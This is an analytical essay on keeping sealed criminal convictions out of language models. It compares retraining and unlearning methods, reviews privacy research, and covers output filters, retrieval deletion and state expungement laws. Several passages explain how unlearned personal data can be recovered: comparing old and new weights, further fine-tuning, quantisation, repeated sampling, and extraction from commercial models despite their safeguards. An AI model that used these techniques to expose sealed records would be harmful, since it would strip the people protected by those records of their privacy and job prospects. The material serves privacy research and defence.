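A developer that already trains a new model every year can leave out some documents at little extra cost. Most of that cost comes from finding the documents, and one search can cover everyone on a year's lists. Bogen and colleagues note that a developer might have to retrain the same model many times even if it batches requests.

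A developer could also strip names from reports of offences likely to be sealed before training, without waiting for sealing orders. Virginia publishes the offences that qualify for automatic sealing and the seven-year waiting period, so the developer can predict that many petit larceny convictions from 2016 have been sealed or soon will be. Stripping these names would also remove some people who have since reoffended and whose records remain open, but a general-purpose chatbot has little use for information about their old thefts. The name in any report the software finds has exactly zero influence on the weights, and no deadline applies because the model was never trained on it.

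### What a before-and-after comparison reveals

Removing a record from a model can reveal the record. Someone with a copy of the old weights can compare the probabilities that the old and new models assign to "petit larceny" after Reyes's name. If the probability has dropped sharply for her but barely changed for other people, the obvious explanation is that she had such a conviction and the developer removed it. This comparison can expose the conviction even if the old model never stated it in an answer.

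*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Chen and others, who compared a model's predictions before and after unlearning to work out which examples had been in its training data. Hu and others used both versions of the model to infer the features and labels of the removed data. Zheng and colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't always need the old version. They devised four attacks that use only the unlearned model and tested them against five unlearning methods on four image datasets. The attacks could identify which category the developer had removed, and one type used only the model's output probabilities.

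Removing a whole category leaves a much larger gap than removing 12 documents. In MNIST, one of the four image sets, a category is about 6,000 of 60,000 pictures. So the result doesn't show that anyone could find Reyes by examining a retrained language model on its own. Comparing the models from before and after retraining is the greater risk to her, especially if the developer publishes the weights. Zheng and colleagues consider such comparisons unrealistic in many settings because developers normally replace the old model with the new one, but anyone who downloaded the old weights still has them.

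Exact retraining doesn't prevent this, because comparing the old and new models can identify Reyes even if the new weights are completely independent of her documents. A privately trained model that nobody alters after a request leaves no second version to compare. A developer that does retrain can make the comparison harder to interpret by waiting until it also has a year of new text to add, because a lower probability for one name could then have many causes.

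## Editing a trained model to forget a person's record

Retraining could leave Reyes's conviction in a working model for more than a year. Editing is much faster, because the developer only trains the finished model a little further to make it less likely to state the conviction. The developer doesn't need to find all 12 documents, because a few sentences that state the conviction can serve as the text to forget. But no proof limits how far the edited weights are from those of a model trained without the documents, so the developer has to rely on tests.

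### Three ways to change the weights

Most editing methods, as Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, minimise a sum of roughly this form:

forget term + λ · retain term.

The forget term falls as the unwanted text becomes less probable. The retain term is usually the ordinary training loss on a sample of text worth keeping, so it falls as the model predicts that text better. Some developers instead penalise any change in the model's predictions on that sample. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

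Gradient ascent is the oldest of the three methods. Ordinary training makes the actual next words more probable, and gradient ascent runs the same procedure in reverse. Let x be "Dana Reyes, 24, of Roanoke, guilty of" and let y be "petit larceny". The forget term is

log P_θ(y | x),

averaged over all the text to forget, where P_θ is the probability under the current weights θ. This term has no minimum. Cutting the probability from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 lowers it by as much as the previous tenfold cut did, so the pressure on the weights never eases. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse: the model's general performance soon drops to zero and it writes gibberish.

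Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), compares the current probability with P₀, the probability under the original weights. Its forget term is

(2/β) · log(1 + (P_θ(y | x) / P₀(y | x))^β),

where β is a setting that the developer chooses. The term cannot fall below zero. Each passage changes the weights as it would under gradient ascent, but multiplied by

2P_θ^β / (P_θ^β + P₀^β).

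With β at 1, this multiplier starts at 1 and drops to about 0.02 once "petit larceny" is a hundredth as probable as it was, so the edit slows down by itself. Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. NPO may also forget less. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that gradient ascent removed the targeted data more strongly.

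Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts inside the model instead of on its output. Each layer of a language model turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, for the next layer to work on. RMU minimises

‖h_θ(x_f) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h_θ(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖².

Here h_θ and h₀ are the activations at one chosen layer in the edited and original models, x_f is a passage to forget, and x_r is one to keep. The vector u points in a fixed random direction, c sets its length, and α weights the retain term. After the edit, a question about Reyes produces something close to noise at that layer, so the later layers receive little usable information. The retain term protects other knowledge only as far as the sample of retained text represents it.

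None of these methods finds the conviction in the weights and deletes it. PISCES, a newer method that Xu and colleagues review, comes closer by looking for directions in the weights that correspond to a single concept and editing only those. It seems unlikely to find such a direction for a private person mentioned in 12 documents.

### Invented authors and real emails

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) introduced the standard test in *TOFU*. They invented 200 authors and had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each. They trained a model further on all 200, edited it to forget 2, 10 or 20 of them, and compared it with a model that had been trained on only the others. For each question about a forgotten author, they calculated the probability each model assigned to several wrong answers relative to the right one. They then compared the two models' scores with a statistical test. A p-value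 below 0.05 means that the edited model is distinguishable from the one that never learned about those authors.

Maini and colleagues first tested four simple methods, including gradient ascent, and none reached a p-value of 0.05, even when the model had to forget only two authors. Later in 2024, NPO with a retain term was the only method to reach 0.05 with 20 authors while largely preserving the model's other abilities. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) then reported a p-value of 0.99 for two authors.

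That last figure is weak evidence because it rests on only 40 questions about two authors. With so few questions, the test will usually miss a difference between the models unless the share of scores below some value differs by about 30 percentage points. With 400 questions, a difference of 10 points is enough for the test to detect. A developer who removed only Reyes's conviction would have just a handful of questions to ask, so passing the test would mean very little.

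TOFU is still the de facto testbed, according to *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025), but it differs from Reyes's case in several ways. As *FAME* (2025) objects, it tests only the removal of everything about a person, whereas real requests often concern only part of the information. Reyes wants the model to forget her conviction but doesn't mind if it knows that she volunteered for a charity. Like TOFU, *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) uses invented profiles, and it acknowledges that they lack the noise and ambiguity of real personal data. *PPU-Bench* (2026) tests the removal of chosen facts that models learned about real people in their original training, but those people are public figures with Wikipedia pages, and the models handle images as well as text.

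MUSE (Shi and colleagues, 2024) sets six criteria for unlearning. The edited model should not reproduce the text, answer questions about the facts in it, or show signs of having been trained on it. It should keep its other abilities, and the method should still work when there is a lot of text to forget and when requests are repeated. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports results for the first four criteria on MUSE's news articles. Gradient ascent without a retain term left the model useless, with scores of zero both for reproducing the forgotten articles and for knowledge of the articles it should have kept. NPO with a retain term cut the reproduction score from 58.4 to 0.3. But the model still scored 46.1 on questions about the forgotten articles, compared with 33.1 for a model retrained without them, and its score for knowledge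 of the articles it should have kept fell from 55.2 to 38.6.

The closest test to a personal record is *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model with three billion weights on some news articles and the emails of employees at Enron, an American energy company whose correspondence a regulator made public. It edited the model with 19 methods to forget personal details such as email addresses, then measured how many details it could still obtain in three ways: asking directly, giving examples before the question, and asking after training the edited model on 50 examples. The table gives the percentage of details recovered when the edit covered a fifth of the records. The last column is the score on questions about the news articles, which the model was supposed to retain.

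| Model | Direct question | With examples | After further training | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5 | 29.9 | 60.6 | 27.4 |
| Retrained without the emails | 0.02 | 5.0 | 13.1 | 26.7 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.2 | 0.4 | 53.1 | 27.6 |
| NPO with retain term | 0.4 | 0.2 | 57.6 | 24.6 |
| RMU | 0 | 0 | 18.3 | 8.4 |
| Trained to answer "I don't know", with retain term | 21.8 | 29.6 | 66.7 | 33.5 |

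Gradient ascent and NPO almost stopped the model from revealing the details in conversation, but training it to answer "I don't know" made it reveal more than before. The results also depended heavily on the type of retain term. When Chen and colleagues penalised changes in the model's predictions instead of training it on the news articles, the models edited with gradient ascent and NPO each still leaked 12.2 per cent of the details on direct questions.

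No method is best on every measure. Xu and colleagues describe OpenUnlearning, a framework that runs competing methods on TOFU under matched conditions. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, ranks above RMU on a combined score for memorisation, privacy and general ability. RMU suppresses more but loses more ability. The ranking depends on which measures the score includes, and a version of gradient ascent ranks higher when privacy is left out.

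### Whether the conviction is still in the weights

A model that no longer outputs a fact may still contain it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) devised a test for this. They edited a model to forget a set of facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, then retrained it on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. The retraining could not have taught the model the remaining fifth, so any correct answers beyond chance must have come from information still in the weights.

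Retraining the edited model restored at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the unedited model reached after the same retraining, for facts learned in the original training. The result held for gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU and training on wrong answers, in edits that reduced the model's accuracy elsewhere by no more than 5 per cent. Stronger edits that did more damage often failed too. The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing accounts for part of the 88 per cent, but accuracy came close to its original level.

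The one exception was a test in which Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays for invented people in a short extra round of training, then tried to edit them out. The recovery rate was below 35 per cent for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers. A model that had never learned the birthdays could reach 31.2 per cent accuracy after the same retraining, so these edits seem to have removed most of the information. RMU still left most of it in place.

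This exception weakens the evidence from other tests. TOFU and PrivUn both add the personal facts in an extra round of training, but the model learned of Reyes's conviction from 12 documents in its original training text. A method that passes TOFU could therefore do worse on her record.

PrivUn's results are discouraging even for facts added late. After further training on 50 examples, the model edited by gradient ascent produced 53 per cent of the details, not far below the original model's 61 per cent. RMU held recovery to 18 per cent, close to the 13 per cent for a retrained model, but its score on the news questions fell by more than two-thirds, so some of its resistance to recovery may reflect general damage. Chen and colleagues compared activations layer by layer and found that most methods had mainly changed the final layers, while much of the information seems to persist in the earlier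 ones.

Deleted knowledge can also return by accident. To run a model on cheaper hardware, people often quantise it, rounding each weight to one of a small number of values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues edited models by gradient ascent and NPO with retain terms. On average, the edited models kept 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, but this rose to 83 per cent after rounding to 4 bits, which allows 16 values.

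Developers change each weight only slightly, to avoid damaging the model, and 4-bit rounding can erase changes that small. If the largest weight in a group is 200, rounding turns everything between −12.5 and 12.5 into zero. An edit that moves a weight from 3 to 5 then disappears, and the rounded model is almost the same as a rounded copy of the original. With 8 bits the steps are 16 times finer, and quantisation restored little of what the edits had removed.

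Several remedies reduce recovery but can damage the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues made larger changes to only the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted text. On the Harry Potter novels, this cut the reproduction score of a quantised NPO model from 66 to zero. Combined with gradient ascent, however, it reduced the model's score on a test of truthfulness from 35.1 to 0.2, and the results depended heavily on the settings. Chen and colleagues constrained several layers at once, which did less damage than RMU and lowered recovery after further training to about 30 per cent, still more than twice the figure for retraining. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed to resist further training, and recovered as much as they did from an unedited model. Other researchers alternate between attacking the model and repairing it, but Xu and colleagues caution that resistance to the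 attack used in training does not imply resistance to others.

### Damage to what the model knows about other people

Editing a model to forget Reyes's record can also change what it outputs about other people. When Maini and colleagues made a model forget ten invented authors, its answers about the other invented authors deteriorated sharply, its answers about real authors deteriorated less, and its general knowledge hardly changed. The damage was worst for the material most similar to what they had removed, which in Reyes's case would be the entries on other defendants in the newspaper's round-up, because they have the same form as hers.

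PrivUn directly measured how forgetting spreads to other records. After gradient ascent on a fifth of the records, those in the edit and those outside it were almost equally recoverable, both through direct questions and after further training. The best predictor of whether the model would lose one person's details along with another's was whether their records would change the weights in the same direction during training, with a correlation of 0.73. Email contact between the two people did not predict it.

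Editing some records out of a model can also suppress others, which could help with record clearance. A developer in Virginia has no list of sealed cases, but if it edited out the few convictions it knew about, the model might stop repeating many others. In PrivUn, editing 5 per cent of the records reduced recovery of the rest by direct questions to below 1 per cent. But the same effect would reach convictions that are still public, and the developer could not choose which ones.

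In *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) warn of an "onion effect", in which removing some people's data exposes others who were previously less vulnerable to privacy attacks. A developer that tested only the people whose data it removed would miss this.

Repeated edits add to the damage. A developer that followed Virginia's monthly sealing orders would edit the same model 12 times a year, and Shi and colleagues found in 2024 that the methods they tested on MUSE could not sustain successive requests. Zhang, Lin and colleagues made a model forget 90 per cent of TOFU at once without ruining it, but only after giving the retain term 12 times the weight of the forget term. A series of small edits is a different problem, because each can undo part of an earlier one. Xu and colleagues recommend retesting all earlier targets after every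 new request, so testing would grow each month.

O³, a newer method for repeated requests, stores each edit in a small add-on to the weights and uses a detector to decide when a question should activate it. On seven datasets, it preserved more of the model's general ability than competing methods. But the detector has to recognise questions about the people whose data the developer removed, which brings back the problem of keeping a list of sealed cases in some form. O³ also leaves the original weights unchanged.

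### Answers that give the edit away

An edited model may answer so strangely about Reyes that a reader can tell something is missing. Maini and colleagues asked a model about the plans of Raven Marais, an author it was supposed to forget. The answer began normally and then repeated the word "running". An employer who got such a reply about one applicant and sensible replies about the others would have good reason to wonder why. Like a refusal, such a reply distinguishes Reyes from someone with no record, and so breaches the right of denial.

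The sign that a model was edited can be subtler than gibberish. In PrivUn, when Chen and colleagues put examples before the question, the retrained model, which had never seen the emails, still guessed 5 per cent of the details, while models edited by gradient ascent or NPO produced less than half a per cent. Marino and colleagues describe this as over-forgetting, which can reveal that a person's data was in the training text. MUSE's privacy score, which should be near zero, shows the same overshoot. On the news articles, it went from −99.8 for the original model to 107.2 after NPO with a retain term.

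Fluent answers can do harm if they are false. Zhang, Lin and colleagues count NPO with a retain term as successful when its answers have the right form but the wrong content. Wrong content is harmless when the question is about the genre of an invented author's novels, but a model edited this way might invent a worse offence when asked what Reyes was convicted of, as a privately trained model might. A low recovery score doesn't show whether the model now mentions no conviction or invents one, so the developer needs to read the answers.

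### When resistance to ordinary questions is enough

Defenders of editing can reply that most of the recovery experiments are too strict a test. Virginia's sealing law mainly forbids disclosure, and an employer who asks a chatbot a question doesn't retrain the model first. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may not strictly require removing information. Bogen and colleagues likewise think that suppression may satisfy some laws, and that it may matter whether exposing the information takes unusual, adversarial use.

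For a model that only its developer can modify, this reply is fairly strong. In PrivUn, NPO with a retain term cut the share of details revealed by a direct question from 14.5 to 0.4 per cent, though the retrained model revealed only 0.02 per cent. If a model had learned all of the roughly 112,000 convictions that Virginia expects to seal automatically, and leaked them at the same rates, one direct question about each would reveal about 400 after editing and about 20 after retraining.

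The reply fails for open weights, which anyone can download. Deeb and Roger's experiment requires only a set of similar facts, and for Reyes those could be other people's public convictions. Users also routinely quantise open models without intending to recover anything. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies if an edit turns out to have failed.

Keeping a model's weights closed does not prevent every kind of recovery. The developer may quantise its own model to save money, so it should test the version customers use. Many developers also let customers train a hosted model further on their own data, and Chen and colleagues point out that this allows recovery without direct access to the weights. For example, a screening company might train such a model on thousands of lawful, unsealed conviction records so that it writes reports in the right format. This closely resembles Deeb and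 Roger's test, and it could bring back convictions that the developer had edited out, including Reyes's, which the company would have no reason to look for. A developer that relies on editing would therefore have to bar this kind of training or retest each customised model before anyone uses it.

The argument from ordinary use also covers only disclosure. It is not a defence against a ban on keeping the record, such as Texas's, if that ban applies to a model's weights.

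## Keeping the record out of a model's answers

A developer that must not disclose sealed convictions needs to know how likely its model is to state one, and needs a way to prevent this that doesn't require a list of sealed cases.

### How researchers measure extraction

In the usual test, a researcher splits a passage from the training text in two, gives the model the first part (often 50 tokens), and checks whether it continues with exactly the second part. Most tests use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The same prompt then gives the same continuation every time, so the test has a yes-or-no result.

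Chatbots usually choose at random among the more probable tokens, and a user can ask again, so a chatbot can reproduce a passage that the greedy test misses. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. The model's first choice was correct for 36 tokens in a row, but the correct 37th token was only its second choice. Greedy decoding went wrong there and did not return to the passage. With random sampling, the model had a 16.2 per cent chance of reproducing the whole passage.

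If a single answer reveals the text with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent answers reveals it is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

At 16.2 per cent per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 65 per cent in six attempts and 95 per cent in 17. The attempts can come from different people. If 50 employers each ask a chatbot that has a 2 per cent chance of mentioning Reyes's conviction, the chance that at least one of them finds out is about 64 per cent. The developer can find p for a given wording without thousands of trials by running the text through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens.

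Repeated sampling gives much higher extraction rates than greedy decoding. Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion weights, on 10,000 passages from the Enron emails. The extraction rate was 3.07 per cent with greedy decoding and reached 16.07 per cent with enough sampling attempts.

A model can complete a passage correctly without having memorised it, because some text is easy to guess. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 2 32B the start of Wikipedia passages. The model completed the next ten tokens correctly for 7.54 per cent of the passages in its training text, and for about 1.84 per cent of similar passages written after its training ended. About a quarter of the correct completions of training text could therefore have been guesses. With 50 tokens to complete, the rates were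 0.74 and 0.04 per cent. The name of an offence is only a few tokens long, so guessing is a serious problem in tests on criminal records.

They propose scoring comparable text that the model cannot have seen, and claiming memorisation only when the suspect text scores higher than nearly all of it. For Reyes, a tester could measure the probability the model gives to "petit larceny" after her name and after the names of 99 similar people with no record. If hers is the highest, the chance of that happening by luck is one in 100. A stronger claim would require comparing her with more people.

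This method also detects text that is in the weights but no user would ever see. By this test, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*. Only 12.3 per cent of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. Some of the rest would take longer than the age of the universe to extract, even at 1,000 attempts a second. A duty of non-disclosure concerns only text that people can realistically extract, whereas a ban on keeping a record, like Texas's, could also cover text that stays in the weights.

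Requiring an exact match leads to the opposite error, an undercount. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to five token changes in a 50-token passage, which raised OLMo 2 32B's measured extraction rate on Wikipedia from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent. The undercount can grow with the size of the model. On *The Great Gatsby*, the looser test found 76 additional passages in the smallest Llama 2 model and 1,606 in the largest, which has ten times as many weights. Even the looser test is too strict to catch every disclosure of a conviction. "She was once caught stealing and found guilty" discloses Reyes's offence but shares hardly a word with the newspaper's line.

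### What models memorise about people

Larger models generally reveal more personal details, too. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) tested Pythia models on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from their training text. Given the text that came before each one, the smallest model completed 2.7 per cent exactly and the largest, with 6.9 billion weights, completed 13.6 per cent. The largest model completed almost 20 per cent of the email addresses but fewer than 5 per cent of the phone numbers. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) reports that GPT-J, another open model, completed a similar share of email addresses, 16 per cent. It completed far fewer when the prompt only linked a person to an address instead of repeating the original text.

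Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that such tests exaggerate memorisation because the prompt often reveals the answer. They tested multilingual models on personal details in 32 languages. The largest model completed only 1.08 per cent of email addresses and 0.23 per cent of phone numbers. In the successful cases, the prompt already contained most of the answer, such as a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two. When they excluded such prompts, the success rate fell almost to zero.

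The objection is strong for email addresses, which often contain the owner's name, but weaker for convictions, because nothing about the name Dana Reyes suggests larceny. Still, it shows that we can learn little from prompts copied out of the training text about what a model would reveal to an employer who knows only an applicant's name.

The most relevant experiment for Reyes is *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), which planted made-up biographies, real cases from the European Court of Human Rights and other documents in the training text a known number of times. After only 16 copies, a model with eight billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, could supply a missing personal detail with almost perfect accuracy if the prompt contained most of the other details. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the person's name.

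Sixteen copies is close to Reyes's 12 documents, but hers would make up a much smaller share of a commercial model's training data. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies left a weaker trace when they trained on 500 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion, 150 times as much text as the smaller Hubble models. The order of training also matters, since text that Wei and colleagues planted only in the first quarter left no measurable trace by the end.

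Two other results are less reassuring for Reyes. The larger Hubble models memorised text after fewer repetitions than the smaller ones, and commercial models are larger still. When biographies were repeated many times, a model trained on paraphrased versions was also better at answering questions that gave only a person's name than one trained on exact copies. The newspaper, the mugshot sites and the people-search listings all word her conviction differently.

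The most dramatic results concern famous books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of several books, while other models had memorised much less. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports extracting text from four commercial models in 2025 despite their safeguards, including almost the whole of one Harry Potter novel. But a famous novel appears on the web far more often than a report of a petty theft. The evidence suggests that a model would probably not name Reyes's offence to someone who knew only her name, but might complete the newspaper's line for someone who already had most of it.

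### Deduplication and redaction

Since repetition makes text easier to extract, many developers remove duplicates before training. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment by Lee and others in which models trained on deduplicated text produced about a tenth as much memorised text when given no prompt. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that deduplication reduced memorisation of passages repeated up to about 100 times but not of those repeated more often, probably because the software missed some near-copies.

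Near-copies matter because models learn from them almost as well as from exact ones. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, planted ten versions of a 100-token passage in a model's training text and measured how reliably a test could detect that the model had seen it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.90 for ten exact copies and 0.87 for versions with four tokens replaced. A single copy scored 0.59. A common deduplication method removes only exact repeats of at least 50 tokens, so a passage with a few well-spaced changes escapes it. If the websites that copied the newspaper's round-up each changed a few words, several versions could survive deduplication. Reports of the same conviction in different words would survive in any case.

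A developer can also change the training procedure. For the open model *Apertus* (2025), the developers used a technique called goldfish loss, which leaves about one token in 50 out of the training calculation. The software uses the preceding text to choose which tokens to skip, so it skips the same ones in every copy of a passage. In tests on models with up to eight billion weights, this largely prevented recitation of long passages, though not entirely for the largest model and the most repeated text. It does much less for a short fact, because a word such as "larceny" has only about a 2 per cent chance of being skipped, and a differently worded report gives the model another chance to learn it.

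Redaction means removing the personal details from the text. It works best for details with a fixed format, but even these are hard to find accurately. Subramani and colleagues wrote improved rules for finding phone numbers, but only about 30 per cent of the strings the rules flagged were phone numbers. A conviction has no fixed format, so software would have to detect that a sentence attributes an offence to a private person. Subramani and colleagues considered tools based on language models too slow for a whole training corpus. A developer could reduce the processing time by using them only on court pages, jail rosters, mugshot sites and local crime reports.

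Redacting one person's details can affect other people's privacy. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) trained models on text containing thousands of email addresses, each appearing only once. Some addresses became extractable only after the model had trained further on other people's addresses. When the researchers removed later text containing the same names, all but 10 of 177 such addresses stopped leaking. Adding more personal data raised the leakage of other people's data by up to 7.5 times, and removing one person's data and retraining could expose someone else's. These results favour redacting names from all minor court reports over deleting individuals' details one person at a time.

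### Filters, name blocks and refusals

An output filter checks a draft answer before the user sees it. The simplest kind looks for fixed strings, such as "Dana Reyes" near "petit larceny", and is easy to get past. If an employer asks "Has Dana Reyes ever been convicted of theft?" and the chatbot replies "Yes", the answer contains neither string. A better filter passes both the question and the answer to a second language model, which is used to classify whether the answer attributes an offence to someone. It can recognise paraphrases and other languages, but it will make some mistakes. Neither kind works for a model whose weights people can download, because they can run the model without the filter.

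A cruder method is to block a name altogether. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whose lawyers had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had gone to prison for bribery, which he had in fact helped to expose. Another was David Mayer, which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake.

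These blocks affected everyone with the same name. While they were in place, ChatGPT could not finish a class list that included a pupil called David Mayer or draft a cover letter for another Brian Hood. The errors also drew attention to the people the blocks were supposed to protect, and users soon compiled lists of blocked names. If a name were blocked because of a sealed record, employers could learn from such a list whom to investigate.

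A developer can instead train the model to decline to answer. This requires no extra computation when the model runs, and it often still works when a user rephrases the question. As the earlier calculation showed, the model must also decline for people without sealed records, or each refusal reveals that someone has one.

### A filter list that companies may not keep

A filter that withholds only sealed convictions needs a list of them. General-purpose developers in Virginia never receive one, and registered screening companies must delete the notices of sealed convictions they receive after using them. A screening company might argue that running a filter counts as deletion under the Code of Virginia's definition of "delete", and that it may keep the notice because it hasn't finished deleting while its model could still output the conviction. A court would probably reject this argument,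 because it would let companies keep every notice indefinitely, leaving the duty to delete notices with almost no effect.

Keeping a list of hashes instead of the notices doesn't clearly satisfy the code either, because the list would still contain information from the notices. A hash function turns text into a string of characters that nobody can directly reverse. The company could hash "Dana Reyes, petit larceny", delete the notice and later compare hashes of draft answers with the stored one. But anyone who has the list can hash guesses until one matches. Virginia has almost nine million residents, so with 20 possible offences there are fewer than 180 million combinations, and an ordinary computer can try them all within minutes. Mixing a secret key into the hash stops outsiders who steal the list from doing this, but not the company, which holds the key.

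A filter that matches only the name and offence will also withhold another Dana Reyes's public conviction for the same offence. Adding a date of birth would distinguish the two women, but web pages and chatbot questions seldom include one.

If the chatbot refused to state any private person's criminal history, the developer would not need a list. The chatbot could still read documents that users supply, so Reyes could ask about her own court papers, but the property manager could also upload his 2019 report. But a crime victim could no longer use the chatbot to find out whether a court had convicted the attacker. The developer would also need a rule for deciding who counts as a private person.

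Another approach is to check public convictions, which requires no list of sealed cases because Virginia's courts remove those from their websites. When a draft answer attributes a conviction to a private person, software could search the court's website and allow the statement only if the case is still there. Otherwise the chatbot would reply that it found no public record. That reply would be true, and it would be the same for Reyes and for someone who was never charged.

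The State Police could run such a lookup themselves and answer only "public" or "not public", automating the reply they already give. The state would then see whom people were asking about, unless it used a cryptographic protocol that hides the name in the query. The developer could also learn about sealed convictions. If its model drafts "petit larceny" and the lookup returns "not public", a court may have sealed the conviction, or the model may have made it up. The developer should therefore not log the "not public" answers, because the log would soon become a list of likely sealed cases.

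A lookup would also make mistakes. If another Dana Reyes has a public conviction, the lookup could let through a statement about the Dana Reyes whose record is sealed. It would block some lawful answers because the case was in another state or too old to be online. For non-disclosure, wrongly withholding an answer is the safer error. Of the options that need no private list, a lookup blocks the fewest lawful answers.

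### Search results and document stores

Removing Reyes's conviction from the weights doesn't stop a chatbot from finding the newspaper's round-up through a web search. OpenAI tells users that a successful request to suppress personal data in ChatGPT doesn't remove the data from websites or search engines, so the person has to contact their operators separately.

Document stores have the same weakness, but they allow real deletion. Typically, software splits each file into short passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. It then retrieves the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's embedding. If every passage is labeled with its source file, a company can delete a report on Reyes together with all its passages and embeddings.

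The company must also deal with everything derived from the report, because stored answers, backups and notes that the model wrote for later use can all put the conviction back into the model's answers. A search for Reyes's name would miss a note such as "two of the five applicants for flat 3 have theft convictions". Virginia lets a screening company keep the report itself for disputes, but the company would have to move it out of the store that the model searches.

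On the open web, no single company controls the sources, so shared delisting would help more than separate requests to each chatbot. European search engines already delist some pages from searches for a person's name. A chatbot that uses such an engine may inherit those delistings, but it often rewrites the user's question before it searches. A search for "Roanoke court petit larceny March 2016" contains no name, so the engine could return the round-up, and the chatbot could find Reyes in it. To prevent this, the chatbot would have to apply the delisting to the user's original question and discard the page if the user had asked about her.

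A central list of delisted names and pages would be another sensitive database. Publishers could avoid the need for one by adding a standard "noindex" tag, which marks a page as one search engines should not list. The round-up would stay online in the newspaper's archive, but search engines and chatbots that follow the tag would skip it. Because the round-up names several defendants, the tag wouldn't reveal which of them had requested it. Virginia's law doesn't require newspapers to do this, and the tag would also hide convictions that are still public. It wouldn't affect copies on other sites unless those sites added it too.

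### Convictions that a model invents

ChatGPT's false claims about Hood and about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian in noyb's complaint, did not disclose any record. The question "What was Dana Reyes convicted of?" implies that there was a conviction, so a model is likely to answer with a common offence, whoever the question is about.

Removal doesn't lower the rate of such guesses. Suppose a model answers "petit larceny" to that question 10 per cent of the time for Reyes and 2 per cent of the time for people with no record. Retraining without her 12 documents might bring her rate down to 2 per cent, which would satisfy non-disclosure. But if users asked the question once about each of a million people with no record, the model would still answer "petit larceny" for about 20,000 of them. The comparison group's rate in an extraction test is therefore also the rate at which the model makes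 this false accusation.

A filter based on a list of sealed cases would miss these answers too, because an invented offence is not on the list. Blocking a name helps only after someone has complained, and it also blocks answers about other people with the same name. Checking the public record works better. If the court's website has no matching case, the software withholds the statement, whether the model memorised it, inferred it or made it up. But the filter has to recognise an accusation before it can check it, so a remark that an applicant "has had some trouble with honesty" could get through.

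## Keeping the record out of decisions

For most people with a cleared record, the main benefit is a better chance of work. Prescott and Starr found that wages rose 22 per cent after set-asides under a Michigan law that the CSG Justice Center calls "relatively traditional", meaning it does little about copies outside official files. A hiring tool that still took the conviction into account could cancel much of that gain, even if its output never mentioned the conviction.

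### Four bans, and Virginia's narrower rule

Four states that forbid private employers from using cleared records each define the offence differently. The table draws on the Illinois General Assembly's *Entry of order; effect of expungement or sealing records*, on Justia's *Unlawful Discriminatory Practices* (2025) for New York, and on the legal publisher FindLaw for Indiana and California.

| State | Decisions covered | Key words | Which clearances count |
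|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Jobs, licences, certification | "may not be considered" | Any "expunged or sealed record" |
| Indiana | Jobs, admissions, licences and any other discrimination | "because of" | Those under Indiana's own chapter |
| New York | Jobs, housing, licences, credit, insurance | "act upon adversely" | Those under listed New York provisions |
| California | Jobs and training that leads to them | "utilize, as a factor" | Dismissed or sealed "pursuant to law" |

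The last column matters to anyone who moves to another state. Reyes's Virginia order would not help her under the Indiana or New York bans. In Illinois or California she could at least argue that it counts, since Illinois sets no such limit and California lists its own provisions only as examples.

Indiana's ban is the broadest. Anyone who breaks it commits an infraction, and a court can hold them in contempt. The state also removes one reason employers look for old convictions, the fear of being sued if a new employee harms someone. An expunged conviction is not admissible as evidence of negligent hiring against an employer who relied on the expungement order. The Indiana Lawyer's *COA* reports that an appeals court applied the ban to police forces, but the statute now exempts law enforcement jobs.

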